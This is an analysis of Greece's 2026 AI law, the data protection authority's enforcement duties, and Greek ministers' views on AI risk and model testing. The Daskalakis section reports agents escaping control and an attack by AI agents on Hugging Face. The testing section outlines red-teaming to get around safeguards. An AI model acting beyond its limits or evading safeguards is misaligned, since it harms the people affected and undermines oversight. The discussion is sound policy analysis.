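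The older bans, such as the one on social scoring, have applied since 2 February 2025. In its notice on the new law, the Hellenic Data Protection Authority (HDPA) gave the date as 2 February 2026, a year too late. A company that relied on that date could misjudge how long it had been breaking the law. The error also obscures the fact that the bans were in force in Greece for more than 17 months while no Greek authority had the job of enforcing them.

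The transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. For now, the HDPA can act on banned practices and on missing labels and notices. Its largest task, checking high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, schools and policing, cannot start until the postponed duties apply.

### Can the HDPA do the job?

The delay is useful to the HDPA because the government gave it a lot of work without any new posts. Article 25 gives it two years to fill staffing gaps with employees of other public bodies, under rules meant for newly created services. The article relaxes one of the usual conditions if the employee's current employer agrees. Public bodies with AI specialists will be reluctant to let them go.

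The State Accounting Office gave no estimate of the HDPA's extra running costs. It wrote that the cost of the complaints system, like that of EETT's centre and sandbox, would depend on the facts. It did estimate other costs in the bill, including about €5.9 million for 80 five-year posts for legal staff at the land registry and €59,200 a year before VAT for an online map of parking spaces and access points for people with disabilities. The AI Act requires governments to give their authorities adequate money and staff, and it is hard to see how the ministry could have checked this without an estimate.

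The HDPA can charge offenders for the cost of investigating them, including technical tests, but only after it has imposed a penalty. It therefore has to fund every investigation up front, and it bears the cost of those that find no violation.

Article 11 creates a different problem by making the HDPA a notified body for high-risk systems intended for police, migration and asylum authorities. Under the AI Act, this outside assessment applies to biometric systems, such as facial recognition. The HDPA would assess such a system before the police could use it, and would also handle any later complaint that the system was unlawful. Upholding that complaint could mean admitting that its own assessment had been wrong.

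The AI Act itself gives both jobs to the same authority, presumably to keep commercial certifiers out of policing. Greece's bill could still have required separate teams but does not. The HDPA would be wise to separate them anyway.

The HDPA's fine against Clearview is encouraging because it showed that the authority will take on a foreign AI company under the GDPR. It is unclear whether the HDPA has opened any case under the AI Act yet. AI is also adding to its ordinary workload. In October 2026 it reported a marked rise in the use of AI to write complaints, according to Koumpouras on the technology site Techmaniacs (*Αρχή Προστασίας Δεδομένων*, 2026). The HDPA accepted that these tools can help people organise and word a complaint, but the site's headline described the authority as buckling under the load.

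## What the ministers and the committee say about AI risks

Law 5321/2026 mostly deals with harm from particular uses of AI, for example in hiring or policing. Greek ministers and advisers have mostly discussed risk in the same way. In late 2026 two of them went further. Constantinos Daskalakis, speaking for himself, described dangers in the technology itself, and Dimitris Papastergiou asked the EU to check AI companies' safety claims about their models.

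### The Blueprint, November 2024

The advisory committee called a national AI strategy "of existential importance to Greece", referring to the consequences of falling behind other economies. In the same passage, it listed greater inequality, social division and the erosion of democracy as risks of AI itself.

Two of the committee's seven regulatory proposals were about democracy and disinformation. Daskalakis and colleagues wrote that the risk of AI deception had reached "unprecedented levels", but asked for research into how serious the threats to democracy were. They thought AI could also help democracy, for instance by summarising thousands of people's responses to a public consultation, as Taiwan does with the pol.is system. They wanted new rules for AI in the media and technical experts for the broadcasting regulator. The 2026 offence of removing labels from deepfakes is the closest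 the government has come to following this advice.

The committee gave two estimates of AI's effect on jobs, which measure different things and are hard to reconcile. In its proposals on labour law, it expected AI to affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, with about half of those, or nearly a third of all jobs, facing lower demand, lower pay or outright loss. In its pages on training, it cited a Google study estimating that AI might partly or fully displace 6% of jobs in Greece and benefit 62%. Google sells AI, so the lower estimate of job losses deserves some caution. The committee wanted labour law to protect workers' rights. The government has since repealed the 2022 duty to tell workers about AI that falls below the high-risk threshold.

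The members were more cautious about some uses of AI than others. They warned that predictive software trained on police databases could entrench bias against defendants. But they also suggested automating the calculation of prison sentences to make them more uniform, and proposed a regulatory sandbox for migration and border control. Mistakes in these areas can deprive people of their freedom or their right to asylum.

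The Blueprint does not discuss people losing control of an AI system, AI helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, or the particular risks of the most capable ("frontier") models. Its defence chapter recommends AI for border protection and intelligence work but does not discuss autonomous weapons. The closest it comes to addressing these risks is in an appendix for officials who run AI projects, where the committee tells them to protect training data from tampering and to make sure a person can override an automated decision. This is sensible advice for a benefits office, but it was not written for systems that can write and run their own code.

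These subjects were already well known. A year earlier 28 countries, not including Greece, had signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a summit in Britain. The committee probably left these subjects out because Greece builds no frontier models and the AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for supervising them.

### Papastergiou and the AI bill, July 2026

Papastergiou presented the AI bill mainly as protection for individuals. In an interview with Naftemporiki (*Papastergiou*, 2026) that week, he said Greece had to "address potential models that could pose a risk to personal freedoms". He described safeguards meant to prevent misuse and the exposure of personal data. This fits the government's choice of a privacy regulator as the main supervisor.

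He also said that the debate about AI was primarily about trust, according to Enikos' *AI Act στην Ελλάδα* (2026), published on 11 July. The news site's examples were AI that assesses job applicants, helps to choose who receives a public benefit, or supports a medical diagnosis or a court case. The EU regulation that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which cover most of these examples, was then three days old.

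In the plenary debate, he summed up the government's aim as "innovation with regulation" and said Greece did not have to choose between the two (Carassava, *Greek Parliament Passes AI Regulation Law*). The two sometimes conflict, and the slogan gives little guidance on what happens then. For example, requiring written permission to test outside the sandbox protects the people involved but slows the company down.

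In the same debate, Papastergiou pointed to partnerships with Mistral, a French developer of language models, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. Public services can use realistic synthetic voices, but so can people making deepfakes. Such partnerships are another reason for someone outside the ministry to do the checking.

### Daskalakis's own view, September 2026

Daskalakis gave a long interview to the Greek state news agency in September 2026. By then Zafeiropoulou, writing on the business site Sofokleousin (*Κωνσταντίνος Δασκαλάκης*, 2026), was calling him the committee's former chair, so he was speaking for himself and not for the committee or the government. It is unclear when he stepped down or whether anyone replaced him.

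According to the text in Typosthes (*Κωνσταντίνος Δασκαλάκης*, 2026), he said the risk of people really losing control of an AI system was "still hypothetical", but the risk of unpredictable or unwanted behaviour was "already real". HuffPost Greece (*Δασκαλάκης (ΜΙΤ)*, 2026) ran the same interview under a headline that wrongly described him as calling the loss of control real, which made him seem much more alarmed than he was.

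In his view the unpredictability comes from the way large neural networks learn and work, so better engineering will not simply remove it. He doubted that anyone would ever have a method for certifying that a large language model is reliable. How much this matters depends on what people use the model for:

- A model that helps with a literature search may invent sources or distort real ones. The harm is fairly small, and users can limit it by checking the answers.
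- A model that someone asks how to design a biological weapon should refuse. Developers build in safeguards for this, but experts can get around them, especially if the model is open, meaning that anyone can download and alter it.
- An agent, a system that writes and runs code on its own, can get out of hand unless its operators keep it in a sealed environment without internet access.

As evidence for the last point, he cited the recent attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His remedy works only if the isolation holds, so operators would have to test the sealed environment as well as the agents.

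Daskalakis's doubts about certification are a problem for the AI Act, which requires a notified body to assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. The body can check that the company tested the system, documented its data and arranged for people to oversee it. If Daskalakis is right, it cannot guarantee how a language model inside the system will behave, and a hospital or police force that treats the certificate as a guarantee will be relying on it too much.

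His point about open models also complicates the Blueprint's recommendation to back open-source AI. The modest Greek-language models the committee had in mind are much less dangerous than the strongest open models, but the members did not discuss the trade-off.

According to HuffPost Greece's summary of the interview, he called for strict safeguards and regulatory frameworks. He also wanted AI-based defences, because powerful models are now too widespread to halt their development completely. The site produced this summary with AI and warns that it may contain errors, so it is weaker evidence than his quoted words.

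### Pierrakakis on productivity and cyberattacks, November 2026

Kyriakos Pierrakakis, now finance minister, talks about AI mostly in terms of growth. At a conference on generative AI in November 2026, he said the technology could play a decisive role, even one of "existential importance", in transforming the economy, according to Newpost (*Πιερρακάκης*, 2026). The committee used almost the same phrase, and he shared its worry about falling behind. He said Greece is still well below the EU average in productivity, and Europe has its own gap with the United States to close.

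When the moderator asked which single reform would make Greece competitive in AI by 2030, Pierrakakis said it was finishing the digitisation of the state, which he had started as digital minister. He said the government had already put more than 2,000 services online. The remaining work includes connecting public databases to one another and training people to ask the right questions of the data.

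He named two risks: that cybersecurity will cost more, and that institutions adapt more slowly than technology develops. The reform he chose is partly responsible for the first. Connecting agencies' databases saves citizens from carrying papers between offices, but it may also let an intruder who breaks into one system reach more records. The finance ministry should budget for cybersecurity as part of digitisation.

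Greece's AI law illustrates the second risk, because the government was almost a year late in naming the authorities that enforce it. As finance minister, Pierrakakis is well placed to help those authorities catch up. The State Accounting Office, which is part of his ministry, gave no estimate of the Hellenic Data Protection Authority's extra running costs under the new law.

As digital minister, he left a clearer record in law than in statements about AI's dangers. The AI chapter of Law 4961/2022, passed during his term, was mostly about openness. His emphasis on productivity and costs in 2026 may reflect his new job more than a change of mind.

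### Who checks the companies' claims?

On 1 December 2026, in a debate on AI safety at the EU's telecommunications council, Papastergiou took a stronger position than he had in July. He said governments could not let technology companies decide how much risk society should bear, according to Dounis's report on Sofokleousin (*Παπαστεργίου σε ΕΕ*, 2026). He argued that Europe would make full use of AI only if citizens believed governments could control it.

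He proposed that Europe's AI factories lend computing power to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, so that the office could test safeguards and verify companies' assurances independently. He was speaking as minister, so this counts as a Greek government position. It is still a proposal, and it is unclear whether the Commission or any other government has responded.

Brussels was the right place to raise the issue because, under the AI Act, national authorities mainly supervise particular uses of AI, while the EU's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models behind many of them. The HDPA can act against an employer's hiring software, for example, but it has no general power to inspect a leading American company's newest model.

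Computing power is only one of the things such a check needs. Suppose a company says its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. Testers would need to:

1. get access to the model, preferably including a version without its safeguards, to find out what it is capable of
2. bring in biologists who can tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one
3. try a large number of prompts, including ones designed to get around the safeguards
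4. if the model can act as an agent, let it work for long periods in a sealed computer system
5. compare the results with the company's own, and repeat the tests when the company changes the model.

The AI Act already gives the AI Office the legal powers for the first step, letting it evaluate general-purpose models, appoint outside experts, demand access and fine companies that refuse. The AI factories would help most with the third and fourth steps, especially for open models, which the testers could run themselves.

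Closed models are harder to test on public supercomputers because they normally run on servers that the developer controls. The supercomputers could run the simulated networks and automated attacks around a model, but not the model itself. Companies would be reluctant to hand over a copy because a thief could use it without paying and remove its safeguards. The AI factories would need a secure section for this work, separate from the systems that startups and researchers share.

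Someone would also have to give up computing time. The EU set up the AI factories largely to help startups and researchers, and Daedalus was only due to start admitting users that month. Specialist staff may be an even tighter limit than computing time, since the AI Office competes for them with the companies it supervises.

A well-run test can show that a company's claim is false by finding one reliable way around a safeguard, but it cannot show that no such way exists. This is essentially Daskalakis's point about certification. Such tests are still useful, because at present the public often has to rely on the company's own account.

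### Children and AI companions

Papastergiou also spoke about children, an area where Greece has done more. He backed an initiative by France and Spain, which Denmark also supports, to protect minors from the risks of AI. He was particularly concerned about chatbots and AI companions, programs designed to act as a friend or partner. He said that, in addition to the danger of harmful content, children may become emotionally dependent on these programs, and their mental health and relationships with other people may suffer.

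The committee had raised a milder version of this concern in 2024. It advised schools to introduce AI tools cautiously because nobody fully understood their effects on pupils' emotional and social well-being. It also suggested using AI to monitor pupils' mental health, which needs even more care. The AI Act bans systems that infer pupils' emotions from their faces or voices in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

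Greece has built two tools that can verify a user's age, Kids Wallet and the Gov.gr Wallet. It has also proposed a European "digital age of majority", a common minimum age for using certain online services without a parent's consent. A shared rule makes sense because the large platforms operate across borders and are more likely to build one system for the whole EU than a separate one for Greece.

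Age checks only partly address emotional dependence. They can keep a 12-year-old off a companion app, but they don't protect a 17-year-old who is allowed to use it. A child can also confide in an ordinary chatbot that the school recommends for homework. The EU would have to decide whether the age limit covers general chatbots, and a strict limit could take away a useful study tool.

Papastergiou's other demand, that developers build protection for minors into their systems, deals with this better. Developers would have a clear duty to identify, assess and reduce the risks. A companion app might then have to stop pressing children to stay when they try to end a conversation. He called the negotiations on the EU Kids Act, a planned law to protect minors, an important opportunity to add such measures to the AI Act. The AI Act already bans systems that exploit a person's age in ways likely to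 cause significant harm, but it may be difficult to prove that a friendly chatbot does this.

### Greece's part in international safety work

Greece does not appear to have a national AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The centre that Law 5321/2026 creates at EETT is the nearest equivalent, but its job is to train regulators and advise companies. Greece was not a founding member of the international network of safety institutes that governments launched in November 2024, although the EU was.

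This is a reasonable choice for a country of Greece's size, since the EU can test models for all its members. But Greece then depends on the AI Office to do that work well. Papastergiou's proposal would be more convincing if Greece also offered specialists or a fixed share of Daedalus's computing time.

The Blueprint asked the government to consider promptly ratifying the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It is unclear whether Greece has ratified the convention. The EU signed it in September 2024, and treaties the EU concludes bind its member states, so the convention could come to apply in Greece without separate ratification.

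The 2026 changes to the AI Act would be a better test of Greece's position, because governments had to choose between protecting people sooner and giving companies more time. It is unclear which side Greece took. In December Papastergiou called for the AI Act to be applied effectively, but also for coherent rules that did not place one-sided burdens on European innovation. A government could use the first argument to oppose another delay and the second to support one.
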